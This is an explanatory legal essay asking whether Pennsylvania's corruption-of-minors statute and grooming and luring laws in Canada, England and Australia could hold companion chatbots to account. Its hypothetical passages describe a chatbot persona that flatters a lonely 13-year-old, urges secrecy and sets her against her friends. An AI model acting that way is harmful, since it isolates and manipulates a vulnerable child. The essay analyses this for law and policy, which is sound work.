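# Corruption-of-minors and grooming laws as a model for holding companion chatbots to account

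## Preparatory crimes, grooming and companion chatbots

Several kinds of criminal law punish an adult for conduct that prepares a minor (usually anyone under 18) for sexual abuse, even when the adult has said and done nothing sexually explicit. Grooming offences depend on the adult's purpose. Corruption-of-minors statutes, which are older and broader, depend on whether the adult's act corrupts or tends to corrupt a minor's morals. Legislators now also have to deal with the conduct of companion chatbots, which are AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. According to the North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026), a memorandum for a committee on AI, Connecticut and Washington passed laws in 2026 against chatbots that encourage minors to pull away from other people or hide things from adults. Such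 encouragement looks enough like grooming that the older criminal laws are an obvious place to look for a standard.

A man might write to a lonely 13-year-old girl he has never met, telling her that nobody else understands her and that she should keep their talks secret. If he does this to make sexual abuse easier, he may already have committed a crime in some places, even if he has not mentioned sex or tried to meet her. If he does it because he is lonely too, a grooming offence does not cover him, though a corruption-of-minors statute conceivably might. If a companion chatbot sends her the same messages, nobody typed them, so it is unclear whose reasons a court would examine. The software may have no reasons, and the company that offers it to the public (the operator) may never have foreseen those messages.

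### Conduct and state of mind

A crime ordinarily requires both conduct, meaning something the accused did or, less often, failed to do, and a mental element, the state of mind that the prosecution must prove. American lawyers usually classify states of mind using the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1962. The code is not itself law, but many legislatures have adopted it in whole or in part, as Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains.

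The template has four levels of fault, which can be illustrated with a 14-year-old boy and a bottle of vodka. An adult who buys it for him because she wants him drunk acts with purpose, because that result is her "conscious object". A shopkeeper who knows the boy's age from his school card and sells him the bottle anyway acts with knowledge, even though he wants only the money. (Where the law is concerned with a result, knowledge means being aware that the result is practically certain.) If the shopkeeper merely suspects that the boy is under age and decides not to ask, he is reckless, because he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If the boy is in school uniform and the shopkeeper never looks up from his phone, he is negligent, because he should have been aware of the risk and was not. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding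 or reasonable person would behave, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

Pennsylvania, which has a corruption-of-minors statute, copied these levels into its own code almost word for word, replacing "purposely" with "intentionally". Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, a criminal statute that does not specify a mental element requires at least recklessness. The *Model Penal Code* mostly limits crimes with no mental element to petty violations and to statutes outside the code whose drafters plainly meant not to require fault.

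Purpose, knowledge and recklessness are states of mind, while negligence is a lack of awareness. The *Model Penal Code* defines an act as a bodily movement, and a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. Under these definitions, a chatbot is not a person and cannot act. A company is a person and can be guilty of an omission, but only if the offence expressly covers omissions or another law imposed a duty to act.

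### From preparation to completed crime

Most planned crimes begin with preparation. A burglar, for example, picks a house and buys a crowbar before forcing the door. At some point before the offence is complete, preparation becomes attempt, which is itself a crime. In many American states, an attempt begins with a "substantial step" towards the crime. In English law, it requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and that point can come surprisingly late. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a teacher had seen a man in the boys' lavatory of a school, and the bag he discarded held a large knife, rope and tape, but he had not yet approached a pupil. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment.

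One reason not to punish people who have only prepared for a crime is that they can still stop. Someone who buys a crowbar to commit a burglary may change his mind, and a law that convicted him for buying it would remove one of his reasons to do so. Crowbars also have honest uses. The earlier the police step in, the less the conduct itself proves, and the more the case depends on a theory of what the accused was thinking.

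Legislatures make exceptions and criminalise preparation where the harm is grave and waiting for an attempt could leave it too late to intervene. A preparatory offence is complete before the harm it aims to prevent, and often before any attempt at that harm. Grooming is one such offence. A 2008 brief from the Australian Institute of Criminology treats grooming as an act preliminary to a sexual offence, so there need not be a real child. A Queensland man went to prison for emails he sent to a police officer posing as a 13-year-old girl.

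When a law reaches this far back before any abuse, the conduct it covers may look harmless. If it covers a friendly message, the mental element is almost the only thing that distinguishes a criminal from a kind neighbour. A chatbot may lack that element, which would leave only friendliness towards a child.

### What researchers mean by grooming

The concept of grooming dates from the early 1980s, when US police noticed that some abusers gravitated to organisations that serve children. Researchers have argued over its definition ever since. In *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming*, Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic (2021) reviewed earlier definitions and proposed their own, describing grooming as a "deceptive process" that sexual abusers use to bring about sexual contact with a minor while avoiding detection. They argue that a definition must name sexual abuse as the intended outcome,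 whether or not the abuse ever happens, because giving gifts and playing games are not grooming without that intent.

They also declined to call grooming a fully conscious process. They noted that some offenders may follow a habitual script without being aware of it, or may not recognise their own sexual motive until shortly before the abuse. This fits poorly with a criminal law that requires a "conscious object", since even human beings can show the pattern of behaviour without full awareness of what drives it.

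The same three researchers had already tested a model of how grooming proceeds. In *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*, Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020) collected 77 possible grooming behaviours from 51 articles and books and asked 18 specialists to rate how relevant each one was. They kept the 42 behaviours that at least 14 of the specialists judged relevant, and these were spread over five stages.

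| Stage | Behaviours kept | Examples | Sexual content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | 9 | The child is lonely, lacks confidence or is not close to her parents | None |
| Gaining access and isolating the child | 5 | Time alone together; separating the child from friends and family | None |
| Building trust | 10 | Attention, compliments, gifts, a "special relationship" | None |
| Desensitising | 10 | Sexual talk; gradually increasing touch | Nearly always, though some contact is made to look innocent |
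| Keeping control afterwards | 8 | Encouraging secrets; telling the child she is special; threatening to abandon her | Often none in the words themselves, but abuse has already taken place |

Twenty-four of the 42 behaviours belong to stages that can occur without any sexual content. The stages need not come in order, and an offender may skip one or return to an earlier one if the child resists.

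The model covers only in-person grooming. This matters for the request to keep secrets because Winters and colleagues place secrecy at the end, after the abuse, while research on online grooming tends to place it earlier. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, a study of grooming chat logs, sets out a sequence from the researcher O'Connell: friendship, more personal questions, a check on whether adults are watching, and then a stage of "exclusivity" in which the talk grows intimate and the child becomes dependent. Sexual topics come only after that. *Why They Speak Up (or Don't)*, on why young victims do or do not tell anyone, describes how offenders persuade a child that the relationship is unique and needs protecting from other people. The two messages to the 13-year-old fit this description well.

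The 18 experts rated a list they were given, and their agreement is not a test of the model on real cases. Later work studied survivors, and *Identification of Red Flag Child Sexual Grooming Behaviors* cites a finding that 99% of adults who reported abuse in childhood recognised at least one behaviour from the model. This is weaker support than the figure suggests, because the list includes compliments. Older studies, which used narrower definitions, found grooming in only 30 to 45% of abusers. A behaviour that is common before abuse may also be just as common where no abuse follows, which is a large part of why people are poor at spotting grooming in advance.

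Elliott (2017), in *A Self-Regulation Model of Sexual Grooming*, offers a rival account that bears more directly on machines. In the first phase, the offender builds rapport, offers incentives, lowers inhibitions and manages the risk of discovery. In the second, he gradually reveals his goal. Elliott dropped deviant sexual motivation as a prerequisite so that the model could apply to other kinds of crime, but it still requires someone with a goal. Conduct that resembles the non-sexual steps, whatever its cause, is better called a grooming-like pattern, which a chatbot can produce. Under the definition from Winters and colleagues, the chatbot is grooming someone only if sexual abuse is the goal.

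### What a companion chatbot is

California enacted a statutory definition of companion chatbots in 2025. The North Dakota Legislature memorandum summarises it as covering AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, as well as game characters that cannot discuss mental health or sexually explicit conduct. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a general assistant such as ChatGPT might well qualify. Connecticut's definition exempts applications that do not present themselves as human, have no human-like features and are not designed to meet emotional needs.

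A companion chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model further, commonly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and this pushes it towards replies that people like. The persona is added on top, often as just a written description of a character's name, history and manner of speaking. The product places this description before the conversation so that the model continues in that voice. Users of the companion app Nomi can write these backstories themselves.

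A companion chatbot's model does not by itself carry anything over from one conversation to the next, so the product saves notes or old messages and feeds the relevant ones back in. The memorandum from the North Dakota Legislature describes chatbots as learning from each interaction. This is true of the product in this loose sense, but the underlying model usually stays the same until the company retrains it. Robb, in *AI Companions Presentation*, writes that Nomi's long-term memory creates the "illusion of a deepening relationship".

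Suppose the 13-year-old mentions on Monday that her friends ignored her at lunch. On Thursday a character whose description says "devoted boyfriend" brings it up again and adds that he would never treat her like that. The persona, a saved note and a trained lean towards pleasing replies are enough to account for the message. Nobody need have decided to cut her off from her friends. (What such products have actually written to children, and why, is a matter of record and of some dispute.)

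### How many minors use them

Chatbot use is now common among American minors, and it starts early. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17. It found that 36% had used a chatbot or companion by age 9, and 73% by age 13, the minimum age for the most popular chatbots. Those who had used AI the day before the survey spent about an hour on it.

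Companion use is harder to measure, because the result depends heavily on how a survey defines it. The survey behind Common Sense Media's widely cited *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) found that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion, 52% at least a few times a month and 13% daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. But the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters" available to talk at any time and, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) points out, counted tools like ChatGPT as well as purpose-built apps.

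McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI*. They found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. The last two figures are probably a better guide to how common relationships resembling grooming might be, though 12% of American teenagers is still a great many children.

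Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Among daily AI users, 54% said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. The survey does not establish whether loneliness leads to AI use or AI use leads to loneliness. Of the children who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group, or about 8% of all the children surveyed, said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

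## Corruption-of-minors statutes and the tendency test

Pennsylvania has had a corruption-of-minors statute since at least the 1950s, and its courts have published enough decisions on it to show how the tendency test works. Under the current version, section 6301 of title 18 of the state's statutes, anyone aged 18 or over who "by any act corrupts or tends to corrupt the morals" of someone under 18 commits a first-degree misdemeanour, which carries up to five years in prison. The same section covers adults who encourage a minor to commit a crime, or who knowingly help one to break parole or disobey a court order. Encouraging truancy is a lesser offence.

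### "Any act" and the morals of a minor

Only an adult can commit the offence. Judge Lazarus held in *In the Interest of J.C.* (2022) that a child who corrupts another child does not commit it. The age requirement is one obvious obstacle to using the statute against a chatbot, which has no age. The statute is otherwise broad, with no list of corrupting acts and no requirement that the act be sexual or break any other law.

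The minor also does not have to be harmed. In *Commonwealth v. Mumma* (1980), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove actual corruption, because conduct that tends to corrupt is enough. An adult can therefore be guilty even if a 13-year-old ignores everything the adult tells her.

Pennsylvania courts use a community standard to decide what tends to corrupt a minor. An act qualifies if it would "offend the common sense of the community" and most people's sense of decency, propriety and morality. This differs somewhat from the statute's test, because the statute concerns the effect on the minor and the community standard concerns other people's reaction to the adult. An act can appal everyone without affecting a child's morals. Judge Donohue reviewed the case law in a concurring opinion in the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Commonwealth v. Slocum* (2014). One conviction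 listed there rested on a man's sexual abuse of his five-year-old daughter. The crime was grave, but it is hard to see what it had to do with the girl's moral character. Donohue found that in case after case, the judges had not explained how the adult's act corrupted the child. They seemed to presume that it did because the act was a crime.

### The misdemeanour and the felony

In 2010 the legislature added a felony, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for adults who corrupt a minor "by any course of conduct in violation of Chapter 31", the chapter on sexual offences. The Superior Court reads "course of conduct" as requiring several acts over time. The Lycoming County Court of Common Pleas (2025) applied that reading and used the community standard for the felony too.

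In 2021 the state Supreme Court ruled on the case of a 20-year-old man whom a jury had acquitted of rape and three other sexual offences against a 17-year-old girl, but convicted of felony corruption. Justice Dougherty (2021), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. James Duane Baker-Myers*, held for the majority that a violation of Chapter 31 is an element of the felony, which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt. The acquittals meant that they had not done so, and the conviction could not stand. Prosecutors can still bring the felony charge without charging a sexual offence separately, but they must specify which offence they mean, and the judge must instruct the jury on it. Justice Mundy (2021) dissented because she thought the guilty verdict on the corruption count was itself a finding that the man had engaged in a prohibited course of conduct.

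Trial judges have since followed the majority. In *Com. v. Stubbs, C* (2026), a Pennsylvania Superior Court case, for example, the trial judge had set aside a felony count because the jury acquitted the defendant of unlawful contact and indecent assault.

Unlike the felony, the misdemeanour does not depend on a sexual offence. When the Superior Court overturned the felony conviction in *Baker-Myers*, it noted that a misdemeanour conviction remained valid, and nobody challenged that point in the Supreme Court. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Anthony Michael Snyder* (2015), a jury in the Lycoming County Court of Common Pleas acquitted a 25-year-old man of statutory sexual assault on a 15-year-old but convicted him of misdemeanour corruption for the same act. The judge let the verdict stand because the evidence was sufficient and Pennsylvania law allows inconsistent verdicts. So only the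 misdemeanour could serve as a model for conduct that is not sexual.

### Commonwealth v. Person

Judge Stabile (2024) set out the facts of *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Gregory Scott Person* for the Superior Court. In June 2021 Person, who was 50, contacted a 13-year-old girl through Facebook Messenger. He asked her for worn pantyhose every week and promised her money and tobacco products in return. On 16 June he picked her up at home, drove her to a shop, bought her tobacco products and took her back. The trip took about 22 minutes. Her mother found a vape pen, learned from the girl where it had come from, and called the police. Prosecutors also accused Person of asking for photographs, but that allegation failed. A state trooper testified that Person had not asked for any, and prosecutors admitted near the end of the trial that they had no photographs.

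The jury convicted Person of misdemeanour corruption, interference with the custody of a child and unlawful contact with a minor. The judge sentenced him to a total of five to nineteen years in prison and designated him a sexually violent predator, but three months later threw out the unlawful contact conviction and its sentence. Person appealed against the remaining convictions, and the prosecutors appealed against the acquittal on the unlawful contact charge. The Superior Court rejected both appeals on 1 October 2024.

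Person argued that his messages were not obscene and that he had been joking. Stabile replied that obscenity is not an element of corruption of minors, either in the statute or in the courts' definition. Person also argued that the First Amendment protected his messages, but his lawyer developed the argument so thinly that the court treated it as waived. The decision is therefore no authority on whether the Constitution protects messages like his.

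Prosecutors did not have to prove explicit content, but much of the case against Person still depended on the sexual undertone of his conduct. When Stabile explained why an ordinary person would have known that the conduct was wrong, he pointed to a relationship with "obvious sexual overtones" between a middle-aged man and a girl of 13. It is hard to imagine a jury convicting Person if he had offered the same girl money to rake his leaves and bought her a sandwich on the way home.

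The unlawful contact charge failed because section 6318 applies only when an adult is intentionally in contact with a minor for the purpose of an activity prohibited by one of several listed laws. The section is thus a version of the purpose test, and prosecutors have to match the accused's purpose to a particular prohibition. Later that October, Justice McCaffery's majority opinion in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Michael L. Strunk* (2024) addressed the meaning of "contact". Justice Wecht's concurrence (2024) summarised the term as referring only to communicative behaviour.

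In Person's case, prosecutors chose the law on obscene materials and performances. It prohibits activities such as displaying, selling, making or advertising obscene material, or putting on an obscene performance before an audience. Pantyhose are not "material", which the law defines as writing and images, and Person was not planning a show. Stabile was willing to assume that the request was obscene, but it still was not one of the prohibited activities. The corruption charge survived because the tendency test does not require conduct to fit a list of prohibited activities.

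The acquittal does not mean the judges thought Person's purposes were innocent. Section 6318 also lists the sexual offences in Chapter 31, and prosecutors might have done better if they had charged a plan to commit one of those and could have proved it. A psychologist testified that Person seemed to be in the early stages of grooming the girl, but only after the jury had convicted Person of corruption, at the hearing on whether he was a sexually violent predator.

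### Convictions for non-sexual conduct

*Slocum* is much closer to the secrecy and isolation at issue with companion chatbots. Samuel Slocum, a Catholic priest in his late fifties, set up a games room in his rectory and invited local boys to use it. He gave one boy, who was 13 when he began visiting almost daily, two iPhones, a laptop, designer clothes and twice the usual pay for chores. When the boy started lying and missing school, his mother banned him from the rectory and told Slocum so in a letter. Slocum sent the boy the letter's contents, told him his punishment was unfair, advised him to hide a laptop from her and kept seeing him. He also lied to the mother when she rang to ask where her son was.

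Judge Platt (2014), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Samuel Barton Slocum*, upheld the conviction for corruption of minors. Prosecutors had brought no sexual charge. They argued on this count that Slocum had enticed the boy to disobey his mother, and the trial judge treated the "pattern of lies and deceit" as evidence of corrupted morals. Slocum objected that disobeying a parent is not a crime. Platt answered that the statute covers "any act", criminal or not, and does not require the minor to commit a crime. Otherwise, he reasoned, the statute would not protect children under ten, because Pennsylvania law does not treat them as capable of delinquency.

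Gifts, special treatment, sympathy against a parent and shared secrets make up a fairly complete grooming-like pattern. The jury could convict without deciding what Slocum wanted from this conduct. But the jury also convicted him of concealing a child's whereabouts, a felony, and Donohue voted to uphold the corruption conviction only because of that crime.

Later that year, the Superior Court went further. Gavin Cerco, a 24-year-old volunteer baseball coach, had sent Facebook messages to a 12-year-old girl on his team. Some gave advice about her training, and others were about his habit of wearing women's clothes. He asked to borrow some of hers and repeatedly told her not to tell anyone. She grew uncomfortable and told a teacher. Judge Mundy (2014), in *Com. v. Cerco, G*, upheld his conviction, for which he had received three to eighteen months in prison. Her two reasons did not depend on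 the cross-dressing itself. Cerco had made the girl a party to his breach of a school policy against private messages to pupils, and he had encouraged her to do something in secret that her parents and the school would not have allowed.

Judge Wecht (2014) dissented. He argued that, without the cross-dressing, the case was about an adult who broke a rule that applied only to him and asked a child to keep quiet about it. He compared Cerco to a diabetic grandfather who sneaks a chocolate bar and begs his grandchild not to tell the doctor. Nobody would call the grandfather a criminal, so Wecht concluded that unspoken disapproval of cross-dressing had decided the case, even though the prosecution conceded that cross-dressing is neither criminal nor immoral.

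Wecht's comparison leaves out a good deal. The grandfather has not sought out someone else's 12-year-old. He also has no influence over whether the child gets to play baseball, and the girl in *Cerco* said such influence was why she had kept quiet at first. But Wecht was right that secrecy and rule-breaking cannot explain the result on their own. Something about the relationship or the subject must also make the secret a bad one.

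Other non-sexual cases mostly involve drugs. In *Commonwealth v. Barnette* (2000), the Superior Court upheld the conviction of a man who had tricked a boy into signing for a parcel that the boy didn't know contained marijuana. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania vs. Darius Walker* (2015), a case in the Lycoming County Court of Common Pleas, a jury had convicted a man of corrupting minors and of possessing heroin with intent to deliver it. Supplying alcohol or tobacco to a minor is a separate offense in the same chapter of the code, so prosecutors can often charge it without having to prove that it tended to corrupt the minor's morals.

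Pennsylvania courts have upheld convictions for conduct that was not sexual and, in one case, *Decker*, for sexual conduct that was not otherwise a crime. Cerco's conviction comes nearest to punishing conduct that was neither sexual nor otherwise criminal. The decision in that case is non-precedential, and one of the three judges dissented, so it only weakly supports punishing flattery and secrecy on their own.

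### What the adult must have in mind

Pennsylvania's legislature used "knowingly" for adults who help a minor break parole or who encourage truancy, but not for an adult who "corrupts or tends to corrupt" a minor. The state's general rule for statutes that specify no mental state, which requires at least recklessness, should apply there. An adult would then be guilty only if he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that his act would tend to corrupt the minor.

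In *Slocum*, Platt quoted an earlier decision requiring that the accused's "knowing, intentional acts" tend to corrupt. This excludes accidents, such as a private message sent to a child by mistake. It leaves unclear whether the accused must also know something about the acts' tendency to corrupt, or only have meant to do them.

In *Slocum*, *Cerco* and *Person*, the Superior Court did not mention the general rule. It could decide the cases without it because each man knew that something was wrong. Slocum knew that the mother had forbidden the visits, and Cerco admitted knowing about the school policy. The trial judge in *Person* found that the defendant "clearly intended to corrupt the morals of the victim". But Mundy also relied on Cerco having "reason to know" that the girl's parents would object, which sounds more like negligence.

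The statute is probably best read as requiring prosecutors to prove a deliberate act and at least recklessness about its tendency. They do not have to prove that the adult wanted to corrupt anyone, let alone that he was preparing to commit abuse. The statute is stricter about age. If the case depends on the corruption of a minor under 16, even a reasonable mistake about her age is no defence. If the minor was 16 or 17, the accused has a defence if he proves that he reasonably believed she was an adult.

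The lonely man who asks a 13-year-old to keep their talks secret is therefore at greater risk of conviction under this statute than for a grooming offence. *Slocum* does not quite cover him, because no parent has told him to stay away. Prosecutors would have to rely on *Cerco* and argue that he was encouraging the girl to hide something her parents would have stopped. The outcome would then depend largely on how the jury felt about him.

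### The vagueness objection

The US Constitution bars criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to tell what they prohibit, or that leave police and juries to make up the standard. In his *Petition for Certiorari*, a request for US Supreme Court review that he wrote without a lawyer, Person (2026) argued that section 6301 has both faults. He compared it to laws against "annoying" conduct and loitering that the Court has struck down, and noted that a federal appeals court had thought the statute broad enough to cover letting a minor watch an R-rated film. The state Supreme Court had refused to hear his appeal in March 2025. No decision on the petition (No. 25-6864) has been found. If the US Supreme Court refused to hear the case, that would not be a ruling on whether the statute is too vague.

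Pennsylvania's answer dates from *Commonwealth v. Randall* (1957), which concerned almost identical wording. Stabile quoted it at length in *Person* and held that it is still good law. The judges in *Randall* thought that phrases like "corrupts the morals" mean something concrete to ordinary people, who can apply common sense to each case. They added that there are too many ways to corrupt a child for any statute to list, and that the law uses many equally general words, such as "fraudulent", "negligent" and "reasonable". They also thought a court need only apply the moral standards of its own time, even though those standards may change between generations.

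This is a good answer in a case like Person's, because any 50-year-old would know without a statute that most people would object to what he was doing. The point about lists is also serious, as the failure of the unlawful contact charge shows.

It does less well in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. James M. Decker* (1997). A 37-year-old man had sex with a 15-year-old girl when the state's statutory rape law protected only children under 14. The legislature raised the age to 16 about four months later. The Superior Court upheld his conviction for corruption of minors, reasoning that his conduct offended community morality whether or not it broke another law. Most people would agree that it did, but anyone who had looked up the law on sex with minors would have found a clear age limit and concluded that the act was legal.

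In *Commonwealth v. Todd Hillman* (2003), a judge of the Lycoming County Court of Common Pleas relied on *Decker* to refuse to dismiss a charge based on consensual sex with a 17-year-old, who was above even the new age limit. Her short opinion did not give the defendant's age. Its reasoning would apply equally to an 18-year-old with a girlfriend a few months younger, and it is far from obvious that "most people" would regard him as a criminal.

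*Cerco* raises a different difficulty for *Randall*. Three judges read the same messages in the same year, and Wecht saw an odd and ill-judged conversation while his two colleagues saw enough for a criminal conviction. If common sense were enough to identify the criminal conduct, the judges should have been able to agree.

The tendency test gives a jury less guidance than a word like "negligent" does. A jury can judge a driver's negligence by the risk of injury, but it has little to go on except its own reaction when deciding whether a message tends to corrupt. Judge Donohue of the Pennsylvania Superior Court made a similar point by contrasting the corruption-of-minors statute with the state's law on endangering the welfare of children, which required an adult to breach a duty of care and concerned physical or psychological harm. She called the corruption statute's wording "highly subjective"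 and the majority's standard in *Slocum* "constitutionally questionable". She would have required an underlying crime, though not necessarily a conviction for it. The majority replied that the legislature had written "any act", and that courts had accepted the community standard for over half a century.

On balance, *Randall* justifies the statute where nearly everyone would condemn the conduct. It is least convincing where only the context makes the conduct sinister, as is usually true of early grooming.

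Applying these statutes to acts that consist only of words also raises a free speech problem. Person argued that his messages were not obscene and that the state has no general power to decide which ideas are suitable for minors, a principle that the US Supreme Court affirmed in a 2011 case about violent video games. That argument fits his own case poorly, since he also drove the girl to a shop and bought her tobacco. Cerco did little except send messages, but the majority in his case did not discuss the First Amendment.

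### Offences of the same name in other countries

Other countries have much narrower crimes called corruption of minors. Article 609-quinquies of the Italian Penal Code chiefly concerns people who perform sexual acts in front of a child under 14 intending the child to watch, or who show pornography to a child to draw the child into sexual acts. Article 227-22 of the French Penal Code punishes anyone who encourages, or tries to encourage, the corruption of a minor. French courts have generally understood this offence as concerning sexual depravity, although its wording sounds as open as Pennsylvania's. The article gives the example of adults who organise gatherings where a minor witnesses or takes part in sexual activity.

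Brazil has an offence of this name that need not involve sex. Article 244-B of its Statute of the Child and Adolescent applies to a person who corrupts someone under 18 by committing a crime with them or inducing them to commit one, including through online chat. As in Pennsylvania, prosecutors do not have to prove that the minor ended up corrupted. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice settled this point in a formal summary of its case law. But prosecutors must prove that the adult committed a crime with the minor or induced the minor to commit one. This condition is stricter than Donohue's, which could be satisfied by an adult's crime against the child. A priest who gave a boy presents and helped him deceive his mother would probably not have committed the Brazilian offence.

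## Grooming and luring offences and the purpose test

Under the tendency test, a jury judges what the adult did, but grooming and luring offences depend on why he did it. The adult does something ordinary, usually sending a message, to a child or someone he believes is a child, in order to make it easier to commit a sexual offence. Without that purpose, he has committed no crime. Pennsylvania's unlawful contact law, under which the prosecution of Gregory Person failed, has much the same structure.

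Other crimes also depend on a further purpose. In English law, someone who enters a building as a trespasser in order to steal is a burglar even if he leaves with nothing. But trespassing is wrong even without the intent to steal, whereas whether a man does wrong by asking a 13-year-old about her day at school depends almost entirely on his purpose.

### R. v. Legare

Canada made luring a crime in 2002, in section 172.1 of its Criminal Code. *R. v. Legare* (2009), a Supreme Court of Canada decision, is the leading explanation of the offence. In April 2003 Craig Legare, a 32-year-old in Alberta who claimed to be 17, met a 12-year-old Ontario girl in a public chat forum. She told him she was 13. They had two private chats, both sexual, and then he telephoned her and made an explicit remark. She hung up, and he did not call again. Both sides agreed at trial that he had not tried to meet her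 and did not intend to.

The trial judge called Legare's conduct "despicable and repugnant" but acquitted him. He thought prosecutors had to show that the chats had facilitated a sexual offence and that Legare had intended to lure the girl for that purpose. Wanting to "talk dirty" was not enough, and the judge feared that a looser reading would criminalize too much. The Alberta Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed. The Supreme Court did not find Legare guilty, because the trial judge had misread the offence and therefore had not made the necessary findings about Legare's purpose.

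Justice Fish, writing for the court, divided the offence into three elements, each of which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt:

1. The accused intentionally communicated by computer.
2. He knew or believed that the other person was under the age limit, which was 14 in Legare's case. (It is now 14, 16 or 18, depending on the offence he had in mind.)
3. He did so for the specific purpose of facilitating one of the offences listed in the section against that person.

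Fish wrote that facilitating includes "helping to bring about and making easier or more probable". His examples included lowering a young person's inhibitions and exploiting her curiosity or immaturity. Under this definition, a message can facilitate abuse months before it happens, since winning a child's trust makes a later offence more probable.

Explicit remarks are therefore not an element of the offence, though they may be enough to prove the purpose. Fish observed that people who lure children often start by talking about the child's home life, her interests or other innocuous subjects. A law that required explicit language would miss offenders who take this more patient approach.

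The accused also does not have to plan a meeting. The section covers conduct that comes before the listed offences, and even before an attempt at them, because Parliament wanted to stop predators before they could abuse a child. Some of the listed offences can also be committed without a meeting. One offence named in Legare's charge, invitation to sexual touching, includes inciting a child to touch herself, which an adult can do by telephone.

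The court read the conduct element broadly, but it was strict about purpose. Prosecutors must prove what the accused himself intended when he sent the message, not just that a reasonable person would have seen the danger. Fish quoted the criminal law scholar Andrew Ashworth, who argues that the further an offence is from actual harm, the more fault the law should require. Fish added that requiring proof of purpose helps keep innocent conversations out of the offence. Recklessness is therefore not enough for luring, though it probably is under Pennsylvania's corruption statute.

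Near the end of the judgment, Fish wrote that the accused's acts need not be capable of facilitating an offence, and that it may not be enough if they are. An inept groomer can therefore be guilty even if his messages put nobody at risk, while someone whose messages leave a child much easier to abuse is guilty only if he sent them for that purpose. A companion chatbot might teach a lonely girl to hide things from her parents, making her an easier target for the next adult who approaches her. Without such a purpose behind the messages, that would not be luring.

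### England and Australia

English law has two offences where Canada has one. Section 15 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 applies to an adult who has been in contact with a child under 16 and then moves towards meeting the child, intending to commit a sexual offence. The intended offence does not have to happen. The official notes to the act, *Sexual Offences Act 2003* (2003), explain that the earlier contact can be entirely innocent, such as swimming lessons.

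The original section required two earlier contacts, and the adult had to meet the child or set off to do so. Later changes made the offence apply at an earlier stage. A 2008 amendment, printed in *Sexual offences* (2010), added cases where the adult only arranges a meeting or where the child does the travelling, and Parliament later reduced the two contacts to one.

Section 15 still did not cover adults who never intended to meet the child. IICSA, the public inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales, pointed out that grooming may remain online throughout. Section 15A, in force since April 2017, partly fills this gap. As set out in Kangs Solicitors' *Engaging In Sexual Communication With A Child*, the adult must communicate for the purpose of sexual gratification, and the communication must either be sexual or be intended to draw a sexual reply. Whatever the adult is planning, months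 of compliments and secrets are therefore not enough under either section without sexual content, an attempt to elicit it, or a move towards a meeting.

The Australian state of Victoria created its grooming offence, now section 49M of its Crimes Act, in 2014, after a parliamentary inquiry into child abuse in religious and other organisations. Victoria's Department of Justice describes the offence as any communication, by words or conduct, with a child under 16 or the child's carer that is intended to facilitate the child's involvement in a sexual offence with an adult. The adult need not mention sex, and establishing a relationship with that intention can be enough. The maximum sentence is ten years.

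Including carers fits researchers' finding that many offenders win over the parents first. Victoria also treats those parents as victims, and they can tell the court how the crime affected them. The department contrasted its law with New South Wales's offence at the time, which covered only adults who showed a child indecent material or supplied an intoxicating substance. That narrower offence was less likely to apply to an innocent person, but it did not cover adults who relied on gifts and attention.

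Queensland's offence, section 218B of its Criminal Code, covers "any conduct" in relation to a child under 16, or someone the adult believes is under 16. The adult must intend to facilitate procuring the child for a sexual act, or to expose the child to indecent matter without a legitimate reason.

Australia also has federal offences for conduct by telephone or internet. Section 474.27 of the federal Criminal Code punishes messages meant to make it easier to procure a child under 16 for sexual activity. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Commonwealth child sex offences*, a guide for sentencing judges, notes that the messages need not be explicit, although explicit language may make the offence more serious. The offence can be committed even if the child is a fictitious person invented by police.

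Carly's Law, section 474.25C of the same code, dates from 2017. It is named after Carly Ryan, a 15-year-old murdered in 2007 by a man who had courted her online under a false identity. It applies to an adult who uses the telephone or internet to do any act in preparing or planning to harm a child under 16, engage in sexual activity with the child or procure the child for sexual activity. Harm includes harm to mental health, though not ordinary distress, so the adult need not have a sexual aim. Canada's luring offence does not always require one either, because the crimes it covers include abduction. An adult who befriended a girl online to push her towards self-harm could be guilty under Carly's Law, but only if he was preparing or planning that harm. Carelessness about her welfare would not be enough.

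### The United States

The main federal offence, section 2422(b) of title 18 of the United States Code, punishes anyone who uses the mail, the internet or another means of interstate commerce and "knowingly persuades, induces, entices, or coerces" a person under 18 to engage in prostitution or other criminal sexual activity. The minimum sentence is ten years and the maximum is life. The completed crime requires the persuasion to succeed. The section also covers attempts, for which prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to persuade and took a substantial step towards doing so.

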